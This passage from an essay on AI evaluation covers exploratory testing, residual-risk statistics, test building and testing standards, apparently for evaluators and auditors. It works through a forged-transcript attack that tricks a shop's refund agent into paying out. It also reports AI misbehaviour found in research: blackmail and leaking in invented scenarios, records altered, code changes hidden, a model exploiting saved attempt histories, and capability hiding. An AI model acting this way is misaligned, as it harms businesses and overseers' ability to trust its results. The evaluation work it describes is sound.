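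Debug testing leaves a lower average failure rate in every row of the example, so the example doesn't show that operational testing is better. Frankl and colleagues also call it "somewhat contrived". In another of their examples, with twenty faults, debug testing leaves the more reliable program after 400 tests, but operational testing overtakes it after about 1,300. When failures are already extremely rare, random sampling has almost no chance of finding one, and debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement, though it can't demonstrate the improvement.

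Frankl and colleagues also measure a fault's importance only by how often users hit it, not by how much harm it does. Repairing the forged-transcript hole in the shop's agent would leave the agent's expected score at exactly 97 per cent, because no prompt tests for it. But the repair is still worth making, because customers who learn of a way to get free money will start using it. A fault that ordinary customers almost never hit can become common within days if someone posts it online, and an estimate based on last month's conversations would miss the increase.

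### Estimating what nobody has found

Testers can learn something about the failures they have missed from the ones they have seen only once. Ecologists have the same problem when they want to know how likely the next insect they catch is to belong to a new species. Take each insect already caught and imagine that it had been the last. It would have been a new species only if no other insect in the catch belonged to it. The share of such one-offs is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next catch will be something new:

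estimated chance of something new = s / n,

where n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to the software under test. The "species" were the routes that inputs took through the code of an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the next input had about a 1 in 142,000 chance of taking a new route. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million.

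Böhme counted routes rather than kinds of crash. The fuzzer never crashed the library, so if he had counted crashes, both s and the estimate would have been zero, which is far too optimistic. An input that causes an undiscovered crash also counts as a new route, so the chance of finding a new route is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit, about 1 in 42 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it measures whether the search is still finding new routes.

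These figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate. A shop wants to know how likely its customers are to meet a new failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that this estimate requires observations from users. Suppose the shop runs a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen customers, and 40 conversations go wrong. Thirty-three of the failures belong to three familiar kinds, and each of the other seven is the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next customer meets a new kind of failure is 7/1,000, or 0.7 per cent.

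An estimate from a small trial is very imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee about the size of the error, which it credits to McAllester and Ortiz. With 1,000 observations, the margin is 16 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. The real error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of failures. The "upper bound" in Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's title is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 25 users and 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true chance averaged 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53 per cent of samples.

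### Why adaptive search distorts the estimate

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that every observation comes from the same random process, but good explorers change what they do when they find something. Suppose the shop's tester had 40 conversations in a day, and the agent wrongly granted a discount once and paid out on forged transcripts three times. One kind of failure occurred exactly once, so the estimate of undiscovered risk is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. If the tester had confirmed the discount failure by repeating it, which is good practice, no kind would have occurred exactly once and the estimate would have dropped to zero.

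Many fuzzers also adapt. They keep any input that reaches new code and try variations on it, which makes nearby discoveries more likely. Böhme (2018) found that the estimates still worked reasonably well, and that the resulting bias shrank as the campaign went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the bias.

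The estimator can also overestimate the chance of finding something new when discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program in which the hundredth run enters a long, unvisited stretch of code. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated chance becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. There are only three, which gives an estimate of 3 per cent. In tests on real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. An AI evaluator would need the same correction if one strange conversation revealed six new failures.

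Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied this kind of estimate to AI agents and dealt with another form of adaptation. Testers tend to check the estimate as they go and stop when it looks good, which gives them many chances to be fooled by luck. Li and colleagues' upper limit remains valid whenever they stop. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using a language model to identify failures, which they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to reach even a fairly weak assurance, which was 95 per cent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure.

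The method also lets testers concentrate on suspicious areas, provided they know how much extra testing those areas get. If a tester tries refund requests ten times as often as customers make them, each new refund failure counts as a tenth of a failure. A program that picks tasks by a stated rule can supply this ratio, but a human tester following a hunch usually can't, so the shop's day of probing gives it no sound estimate of what remains undiscovered.

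The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. The estimated risk never falls if the evaluator treats every failure as unique, but falls to zero after the first few if the evaluator treats them all as the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the repairs already made would not have prevented it. Their limit covers only how often new failures occur, and no amount of sampling can put a limit on the harm from a failure too rare to appear in the sample.

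## How exploratory findings are recorded, reproduced and made into repeatable tests

The shop's day of probing can leave a record that an outsider can check and a finding that others can test for again, even though it can't show how many faults remain in the agent. The record and the finding both depend on what the tester writes down. By 2000, software testers had largely worked out what that should be.

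### Sessions, charters and debriefings

The brothers James and Jonathan Bach were leading an exploratory testing team for a demanding client and needed to know each day what the testers had covered. When they simply asked, the answers could range from detailed notes to "I tested stuff". They solved this by dividing the work into sessions, as Jonathan Bach describes in *Session-Based Test Management* (2000).

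A session is an uninterrupted stretch of testing, usually about 90 minutes, with a charter at the start and a written report at the end. In between, the tester does whatever seems most likely to reveal a problem. Testers who find something important outside the charter may pursue it, and they report what share of the session it took.

The report, called a session sheet, lists the charter, the tester's name, the start time, any data files, bugs, free-form notes and "issues", which are mostly questions the tester couldn't answer. The printed example covers one menu of a mapping program. One bug was that zooming in made the program ask for a CD that was already in the drive. One issue was how to know which details should appear at which zoom level. Someone probing a language model will have many more questions like that one.

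Testers also estimate how they divided the session between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. The estimates are rough (the three shares in the printed example add up to 110 per cent), but they help a manager judge how much a session covered. According to the figures, the team spent 61 per cent of its working time over two months on things other than sessions.

After the session, the tester and the test manager discuss what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it. When the team tried dropping these debriefings, it got poor session sheets and meaningless figures.

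Jonathan Bach admits that a smooth-talking tester could still fool the manager. An assurance reviewer would also worry about how the team handled charters. If a tester spent nearly a whole session off the charter, the manager rewrote it to match the work and saved the original for a later session. The rewritten charter shows the manager what the team covered, but it makes the session look as if it went to plan. An assurance record should keep both versions, because a reviewer also wants to know what the tester set out to do.

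### What an AI tester should record

A tester can usually reproduce a bug in a mapping program by repeating the same steps. But a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, and its provider may have updated it since the first test. An AI tester therefore has to record details of the system as well as the steps.

| What to record | For the shop's day of probing |
|---|---|
| Charter, and the decision it serves | "See whether you can get refunds the shop's rules forbid", to decide whether to launch |
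| Exact system | Model version, the shop's instructions, the order and refund tools, whether the agent remembers earlier chats |
| Access | The chat window and the agent's record of tool use, but not the model's written reasoning |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, which safeguards were on |
| Full transcripts | All 40 conversations, including the 36 in which nothing went wrong |
| Abandoned lines of inquiry | Two attempts to change a delivery address, dropped when the agent granted the discount |
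| Stopping rule | Three 90-minute sessions, whatever they turn up |

Testers can easily forget the lines of inquiry they abandoned. The transcripts show that the tester tried twice to change an address, but not whether the tester gave up because the agent firmly resisted or because something else seemed more interesting. If the tester was drawn to something else, the address tool is worth testing further. Without a stopping rule, a team can keep testing until something breaks, or stop while the results still look good.

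Canadian government guidance from 2026, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers most of the rest. Evaluators should state the purpose, the method, the exact system and its settings, the uncertainty, and any relationship they have with the developer. They should also state whether a result concerns a single try, as a customer of the shop might make, or a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways, as a fraudster might. The guidance doesn't mention abandoned lines of inquiry or stopping rules, probably because it was written mainly for scored tests.

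ISED suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could learn that the shop's agent accepted forged evidence, while the developer, who has to fix the agent, would get the transcript of the successful attempt. A government institute or another trusted overseer might also get the transcript, under suitable controls.

A screenshot of the wrongful refund would be weak evidence by itself because, as *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* points out, screenshots may omit earlier messages, the model version or the number of retries. The paper recommends settling the target, the tester's permissions, the standard of evidence and the conditions for halting before the test begins, then letting the tester explore freely within those limits. For instance, the shop would want to agree in advance what the tester should do if the refund tool turns out to be paying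 real money to customers.

This record-keeping could slow the tester down. A colleague raised this objection with Jonathan Bach, predicting that senior testers would resist the paperwork. Bach conceded that good testing doesn't strictly need so much structure, and recommended the structure for situations where accountability is especially important.

The objection is weaker for AI systems because software can save every message, tool call and setting while the tester works. The Finnish students who tested jEdit had to interrupt themselves to write their logs. Someone probing a chatbot only has to add a sentence of explanation at each change of direction, and an AI auditor can write that sentence itself. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, for example, lets a reviewer read the auditor's reasoning and tool calls as well as the conversation. The written reasoning may not fully explain why the auditor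 chose each message, but human testers' notes are incomplete too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log should contain what the grader saw, its rubric and its decision, so that a reviewer can also check the grading.

With automatic logging, much of the work shifts from writing records to reading them. *Transect* (2026), from AISI and Meridian Labs, describes one evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, or the five turns on either side of an interesting moment. It also recommends checking runs that ended in errors and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

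Evaluators can have a language model read the remaining transcripts, but *Transect* warns that this gives them a lot of freedom in the analysis. They could reword their question to the model until it gives an answer they like. The record should therefore include every version of the question, and software can save these automatically.

### From one failure to a hypothesis

Suppose the shop wants to turn the forged transcript into a test. A second tester first replays the conversation using only the record, which also checks whether the record is complete enough to reproduce it. Each replay begins with a fresh copy of the order system, because an agent that sees an earlier refund on the order may refuse for that reason. Data left over from earlier runs can also help an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests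 by looking at the saved history of previous attempts.

The agent pays in 14 of 20 replays. The finding is real, but with so few replays the true rate could be from just under 50 to about 85 per cent.

The tester then removes one detail at a time and runs 20 more replays after each change. Without the earlier discount, the agent still pays in 13 of the 20 replays, and without the colleague's name it pays in 15. These small differences could easily be chance. But when the tester types the forged approval as an ordinary sentence, instead of copying the layout of the shop's chat records, the agent pays only twice, so the layout seems to matter most. The tester should also try removing details in pairs, because either one alone may be enough to fool the agent.

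The shop should report two rates, because how often the fault occurs depends on who is using the agent. A fraudster who knows the trick will succeed about 70 per cent of the time. To estimate the rate among ordinary customers, the shop searches 40,000 old conversations and finds eight in which someone pasted an earlier chat. Even if all eight had been forgeries, at the same success rate the agent would have paid out wrongly in only about one conversation in 7,000.

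### Why the same replays can't confirm it

The shop now has a hypothesis that the agent trusts any text laid out like a company record. This hypothesis came from the replays, so they can't also be an independent test of it.

Suppose the tester tries 20 different layouts for the forged record, ten times each, and every layout really works 30 per cent of the time. Some will do better than others by luck, and the best of the 20 will, on average, have worked about 58 per cent of the time. A tester who honestly reports that layout's score will therefore report nearly twice the true rate. In ten fresh conversations, the same layout will work about three times.

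In his 1993 lectures *Exploratory Data Analysis*, the statistician John Tukey held that true confirmation requires data collected after the question is clear. But working out the question often depends on exploring earlier data, so Tukey wanted researchers to do both. In *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, Hagen (2018) quotes him as saying that trying to replace either with the other "is madness". Hagen proposes that every confirmatory study should report two samples, one for exploring and one for confirming, so that each paper includes an attempt to replicate its own result.

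One reproduced case is enough to show that the shop's agent can pay out on a forged transcript. The shop needs fresh data to support claims about how often the agent does so and why. Before collecting this data, it should write down the hypothesis, the prompts, the scoring and the result that would count against the hypothesis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers describe their pilot tests, label each analysis as exploratory or confirmatory, and commit to a particular version of the judge model and its prompt. Describing the pilots matters because experiments on AI agents are so cheap that a researcher can try many set-ups and mention only one.

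Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) argue in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* that creativity and verification come one after the other and make each other more effective. They are responding to some researchers' worry that plans made in advance stifle creativity. The shop's case fits their account well, because the tester had improvised for a whole day before anyone needed a plan.

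*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require preregistration. An analyst who knows exactly how a first look at the data shaped the second can, in principle, correct for it. But when a human tester follows hunches, nobody knows exactly how earlier results shaped later tests, and running a few hundred new conversations is much easier than working it out.

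AI researchers can also use future models as fresh data. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later. The first of these, Grok 4.20, supplied the confirmatory test, and nobody could have adjusted the protocol to suit its answers. The shop could do the same with its vendor's next model, though it shouldn't wait for that model before closing the hole.

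### Building the test

The shop's evaluator writes 12 kinds of false record, such as a forged chat, an email from a manager and a courier's receipt, with ten prompts of each kind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting evaluations, asks whether the developers of a test published a plan before building it, including how they would choose and exclude tasks. Without such a plan, the evaluator might quietly drop the kinds of forgery that never fool the agent, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

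The test also needs 60 conversations in which the shop had actually approved a refund and the agent should pay. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing everyone. Anthropic learned this when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. The team had to add questions that Claude should answer without searching, and revised the test many times to get the balance right.

The shop's set of 180 prompts is large for a first version. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small test can detect.

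Before using the test, the evaluator checks the scorer. A program can compare the refunds in the order system with what each customer was owed, which is safer than relying on the agent's statements to the customer. But if the agent promises to pay next week, the order system will show no refund, so a language model also has to read the conversation. Two people grade a sample of the same conversations, and the evaluator reports separately how many bad promises the model missed and how many harmless replies it flagged. The evaluator also runs the whole test on the unrepaired agent, which should fail it.

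Faulty scoring can greatly change a result. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score rose to 95 per cent.

The evaluator withholds four of the 12 kinds of forgery from the engineers who will repair the agent. Withholding whole kinds is better than withholding a random third of the prompts, which would leave the engineers with near-copies of almost every withheld prompt. ISED also recommends withholding some data from any published test, but warns that this does little good unless the proportion is large, since developers can use the published items to generate similar training data.

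The new prompts then join the tests that the shop runs whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. The shop should score them separately, because a combined score would not show how well the agent handles either ordinary customers or fraudsters. If the shop added the 120 forgeries to its 500 ordinary prompts, and the unrepaired agent fell for 70 per cent of the forgeries, the combined score would drop from 97 to 84 per cent.

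Even when the agent gets a perfect score, the test will show whether a later change has brought the fault back. The shop can retire the test if the payment software changes so that the agent can no longer issue a refund by itself, or replace the prompts if later models have probably trained on them. Either way, it should keep the old prompts and a note of why it stopped using them, in case a future tool makes the fault possible again.

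### Bloom: building tests from a description

Language models can now do much of the work of writing variants. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe Bloom, an open tool from Anthropic that builds a test from a written description of a behaviour. They recommend using Petri, the open-ended auditing tool, to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

Bloom's user supplies a seed file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the settings. One model works out what the behaviour would look like and why it matters, then writes scenarios that might bring it out. An agent then acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and inventing the responses of any tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Bloom's main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations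 that score at least 7.

Bloom produces different conversations when it reruns the same seed, so it falls somewhere between a fixed protocol and open-ended probing. Gupta et al. and Meridian Labs both tell users to cite the full seed with every result. An evaluator who needs identical prompts can make Bloom use them word for word in tests with a single question and reply.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether Bloom measures what it should by instructing Claude models to adopt ten quirks, such as flattering the user, and comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom ran 50 conversations per model and repeated the comparison three times. It clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The ordinary model displayed the tenth, self-promotion, about as often as the instructed one.

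This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, well-described behaviour. But the instruction that gave each model its quirk used exactly the same description as Bloom's seed, and nobody has an exact description of a fault that developed by accident. The shop's evaluator might describe the fault as "accepts forged chats" when the model actually trusts anything laid out like a record, and Bloom would then consistently measure the wrong behaviour.

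The researchers graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably raised the agreement. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, which is too few to show much about how well the judge handles any one behaviour.

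Results can depend heavily on which model acts out the scenarios. One quirk was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The gap between the quirky and ordinary versions was about six points with most of these models, but only one point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate may therefore be due more to a model that is poor at drawing out the behavior than to a well-behaved target.

Gupta and colleagues don't recommend Bloom for checking whether an agent completed a task, because the judge may not be capable enough and the tools are simulated. The shop could still use Bloom to write forgeries, then run them against its own copy of the order system and have the program count the refunds.

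### Passing the test with the fault still there

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes several failures that researchers found by exploring broadly, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change. It presents them as "concrete anchor points" for measuring similar failures. The risk is that a developer will fix only the failures that closely resemble these examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of this. Earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer or leak confidential information in invented scenarios. Anthropic researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate of bad behaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples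 also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

The problem looked nearly solved on the original tests, but training on scenarios like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have had a more accurate picture of the model before the training than after it.

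Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked better, even though they never put the assistant in the situation it faced in the tests. About 3 million tokens of these examples produced the same improvement as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the automated audit. The developers could see the difference only because they had an audit that didn't resemble the training.

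Kutasov and colleagues accept that training directly against a test is sensible for some narrow problems, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The shop might think forged chats are a narrow problem too, and it can check this with its held-back prompts. Suppose the repaired agent refuses all 80 forgeries that the engineers could see but pays out on 18 of the 40 they couldn't. The engineers have then taught it to reject certain layouts, but it still relies on what customers paste. A better repair would make the refund tool look for an approval in the shop's own records, whatever the agent decides.

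Once the engineers have studied those 18 failures, the four kinds of forgery are no longer secret, so the evaluator needs new kinds to test the next repair. But new kinds from the same evaluator may miss the same weaknesses as the first four. The shop should therefore pay for another day of open-ended probing after the repair, preferably by someone who has never seen the test.

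## What testing standards and EU rules require

If the shop pays for another day of probing, it will probably want auditors and regulators to accept the result, as well as its own engineers. Software testers have argued for more than a decade about whether written standards allow for open-ended probing. The EU's code for the most advanced AI models calls for it, along with tests that other people can reproduce.

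### The petition against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of international standards on how to plan, run and document software tests. Its first parts appeared in 2013, and in August 2014 the International Society for Software Testing was collecting signatures on a petition to stop it. Testers reacted mostly negatively to the standard, according to InfoQ (2014). Kaner, Bolton and James Bach, who had done much to develop exploratory testing, publicly opposed it. They belonged to the context-driven school, which holds that good practice depends on the project.

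Bolton objected above all to the paperwork. In DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, he calls 29119 an "overstructured process model" with almost nothing in it about testing. He wants people who test medical devices or aircraft software to spend their limited time investigating the software. He accepts standards for screws and phone chargers, which have to fit other things, but he thinks a standard process draws attention away from the individual tester's skill.

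Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that follows the standard's working group, could not see the problem. In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, he replied that any formal test needs a specification, test cases and recorded results, because a sign-off needs evidence and an argument. Banks is right that a reviewer needs a record, but Jonathan Bach's session sheets had shown fourteen years earlier that the record doesn't have to consist of test cases written in advance. Banks also wrote that a formal testing environment is no place for experiments, though he added that nothing in the standard prevents other methods. His remark about experiments is close to what the petitioners feared.

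The petitioners also denied that testers had ever agreed to the standard. James Christie, another opponent, pointed out in a comment on James Bach's blog that ISO's own rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". In the post itself, *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, Bach (2014) recalls a management class in which the rest of the group tired of arguing with him and declared a consensus without him. He accuses the standard's writers of doing the same to the context-driven school. Yet he admits he has used this tactic many times, and says his school doesn't need consensus with the others.

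Banks replied that opponents should have worked through their national standards bodies. Bolton thought this put the burden on the wrong side, since the ISO process favours people with the time and money to sit on committees. The opponents could have done more within the ISO process, but many working testers had no employer willing to pay for years of committee meetings.

Financial interests were an issue on both sides. Stuart Reid, who led the working group, said its seven editors came from a government department, a charity, three consultancies and a university, with one semi-retired. In a check for DevelopSense, Bolton counted six of the nine core members as attached to consultancies, some of which sold help with following the standard. But Bolton sells training in a rival approach, and he admitted that 29119 could be good for his business. These conflicts of interest are a reason to examine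 the arguments closely, but they don't show which side was right.

The argument most relevant to AI was about pressure to comply. ISO standards are voluntary, but Bolton warned that they become effectively compulsory once a government regulation refers to them. Kaner, writing in Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, was more worried about the courts. If a client sues a test consultant for bad advice, an ISO standard is persuasive evidence of what a competent professional would have done. A consultant who worked differently would have to convince a judge or jury that the standard was wrong.

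A reader with 16 years in the industry told Bolton that no auditor had ever asked about standards of this kind. Bolton asked how much of that time the reader had spent in banks, government or drug companies, where standards matter more. Neither had any figures. Bolton never expected the petition to stop publication. He wanted a public record of opposition for when an auditor asked why a tester hadn't followed an "internationally agreed" standard.

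There was also little evidence that the standard would improve testing. Tester's Headache (2014), a testing blog, complained that the standard presented a model of the testing process with no evidence that the model worked. The criticism is fair, and the jEdit experiments wouldn't have supported the standard much, since scripts had no clear advantage in them. The petitioners had no better data for their own methods.

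### What the standard allows

The standard covers unscripted testing and lets organisations adapt its requirements, and its writers can cite both features in reply to the petition. The abstract of the edition that the petitioners opposed already mentions support for "scripted and unscripted testing" (ISO, 2013), and the contents list of ISO's *Software and systems engineering* (2013) includes a clause on tailored conformance, so neither feature was a concession to the petition.

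ISO's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the current edition of the part on test processes, defines exploratory testing as unscripted testing in which the tester "spontaneously designs and executes tests", drawing on existing knowledge, rules of thumb and the results of earlier tests. The shop's tester did almost exactly this with the forged transcript.

Some of the other definitions suit exploration less well. The standard has separate processes for designing tests and executing the resulting procedures, whereas an explorer does both at once. A tester could perhaps treat each message as a very quick pass through both processes, but documenting forty conversations that way would be tedious. Test coverage is the percentage of specified items, such as groups of similar inputs, that the tests have covered. The forged transcript would not have raised that percentage unless someone had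 already listed forged records as an item to test.

ISO's vocabulary also fits AI benchmarks poorly. "Scripted testing" normally means that a person follows a written script, so a benchmark run by a program wouldn't usually count as scripted, even though every item is fixed.

An organisation can claim to conform in several ways, and has to state which one it is using:

| Claim | What the organisation must show |
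|---|---|
| Full conformance to tasks | It met every requirement of the activities and tasks in the processes it chose |
| Full conformance to outcomes | It achieved every required outcome of those processes, possibly by other means |
| Tailored conformance | It departed from some requirements, and described and agreed what it changed and why |

The general concepts part of ISO's *Software and systems engineering* (2022) sets the conditions for tailoring and gives agile software teams as an example of people who might have good reasons to depart from the requirements. The shop could try the same for its day of probing. It would explain that the tester worked from a charter instead of test cases to find failures nobody had predicted, and get the buyer or auditor to accept this. An auditor who dislikes exploratory work could refuse, which brings back the petitioners' worry in a milder form.

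Outsiders have a harder time finding out how much paperwork the standard requires for an exploratory session, because ISO sells the full text. The free preview of the general concepts lists a clause on scripted and exploratory testing but leaves out its wording. Judging by the page numbers, that clause takes up less than a page, while the series has a whole part on test documentation. The free preview of the test processes stops before the clause on tailoring. Even Banks, who defended the standard, called the complaint that it isn't freely available "a fair point".

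The public parts of 29119 show that it doesn't forbid exploratory testing, but not whether organisations that follow it end up doing less of it, as Bolton predicted.

### From software testing to AI testing

ISO's newer standards for testing AI build on the 29119 series. One of them, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (*Artificial intelligence*, November 2025), gives requirements and guidance for applying that series to AI systems, starting from each system's risks.

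The introduction to the final draft, which ISO put to a vote between June and August 2025, repeats the wording about scripted and unscripted testing and extends it to AI systems. The contents list has clauses on levels of testing, special tests for data quality and AI models, and measures of coverage, but no heading for exploratory testing. The text under the headings may well discuss it, and the published version may differ from the draft, but checking requires buying a copy.

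Red teaming has its own document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. ISO's public scope for it covers choosing objectives and lines of attack, planning and carrying out a red-team exercise, and documenting and reporting the findings. The methods are to be aligned with 29119 processes "as appropriate". That qualifier could matter a lot to teams that improvise, because they would need the guidance to accept a charter and a log in place of test cases. A team that runs a stored list of attacks can easily follow a plan, design and execute sequence.

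Nobody outside the working group can yet tell what approach ISO's red-teaming document will take. ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item at the end of August 2026. At that early stage, any draft circulates only among the experts writing it. A companion document on generative AI, part 8, is also unfinished, and ISO plans for it to use red teaming and build on part 7.

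Reid, who led the work on 29119, now helps lead ISO's joint working group on testing AI, according to his biography on the course site Udemy. If part 7 requires a lot of documentation, the arguments of 2014 will probably start again among red teams.

Bolton's point that voluntary standards can become compulsory also applies to these documents. On the cover of the AI testing draft, ISO asks reviewers to consider that drafts may become standards "to which reference may be made in national regulations". ISO evidently regards such references as normal.

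### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes doing and documenting adversarial testing. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones on the market.

The article does not mention open-ended testing. A company could satisfy its wording on adversarial testing with a thousand stored attacks, provided the attacks were up to date. The law leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies may rely on until the EU publishes a harmonised European standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. A company that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to persuade the Commission that its own approach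 is adequate. An ISO document doesn't automatically become a harmonised standard, but European standards bodies often adopt ISO's work.

The Commission published the code in July 2025. The code's testing rules are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which companies sign voluntarily. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

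The chapter covers models, not the products built on them, so it doesn't apply to the shop's agent, but it may apply to the language model inside. If it does, the company that made the model has to consider how customers will connect the model to other software, but the company won't be testing the shop's refund tool.

### Open-ended and reproducible

Measure 3.2 of the chapter supports probing more directly than any other part of the Code. Signatories' evaluations must "include open-ended testing of the model" to improve their understanding of the risk and to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of its capabilities or unplanned emergent properties.

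The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Its definitions also cover other grammatical forms, so the measure's use of "include" makes open-ended testing a minimum requirement. The measure mentions benchmarks and red teaming only as examples of methods. Read literally, it allows a signatory with good reasons to leave out benchmarks, but not open-ended testing.

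The glossary doesn't define open-ended testing, though. The International Network's use of the term would include a fixed set of essay questions graded with a rubric. That reading fits badly with the stated purpose, because questions and a rubric fixed in advance aren't well suited to finding the unexpected. Readers are asked to interpret the Code by its purpose, so adaptive probing is the better reading. An AI auditor that starts from fixed seed instructions would presumably count, since it chooses its own messages after that.

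Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Examples of how to show it include large samples, repeated runs and close reading of transcripts. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

These requirements also apply to open-ended testing. The findings from a day of improvised testing can be reproducible even if the day as a whole can't be fully reproduced. If the shop's tester had been working for a signatory, the company could have reported its replays of the forged transcript and given the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) everything it needed to repeat them. This should satisfy the Code, which lets signatories demonstrate reproducibility in several ways, including replication by outsiders and the secure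 release of test data and methods to the AI Office.

A search that found nothing is harder to check, because there is no finding to replay and the Code has no specific test for how good the search was. The Code does require testers to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and to reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. It also lists "model organisms", models built to have a known fault, among its examples of evaluation methods. A signatory could use them to measure how often its testers catch a planted fault, as Kaur recommends, but the Code doesn't explicitly require that measurement.

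Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few or no safeguards. According to Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for an evaluation for most risks and methods, compared with the one day the shop's tester had.

The full standard of rigour applies to the complete risk assessment that signatories carry out before release and after certain changes. Between those assessments, they run lighter checks at points they set themselves, such as after a certain amount of training. These checks don't have to meet Appendix 3's requirements and can be entirely automated, but a bad result can trigger a deeper assessment.

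### What the AI Office gets to see

Each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all the evaluation results needed to understand those risks and to describe how the company ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must add any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

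Random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best transcripts, but five are too few to reliably reveal a rare fault. Four of the 40 conversations from the shop's day of probing contained a failure, and five drawn at random would miss all four about 57 per cent of the time. In an audit of 2,300 sessions with something troubling in 1 per cent of them, five random transcripts would contain nothing troubling about 95 per cent of the time. The AI Office would need to read nearly 300 random transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one with something troubling in it.

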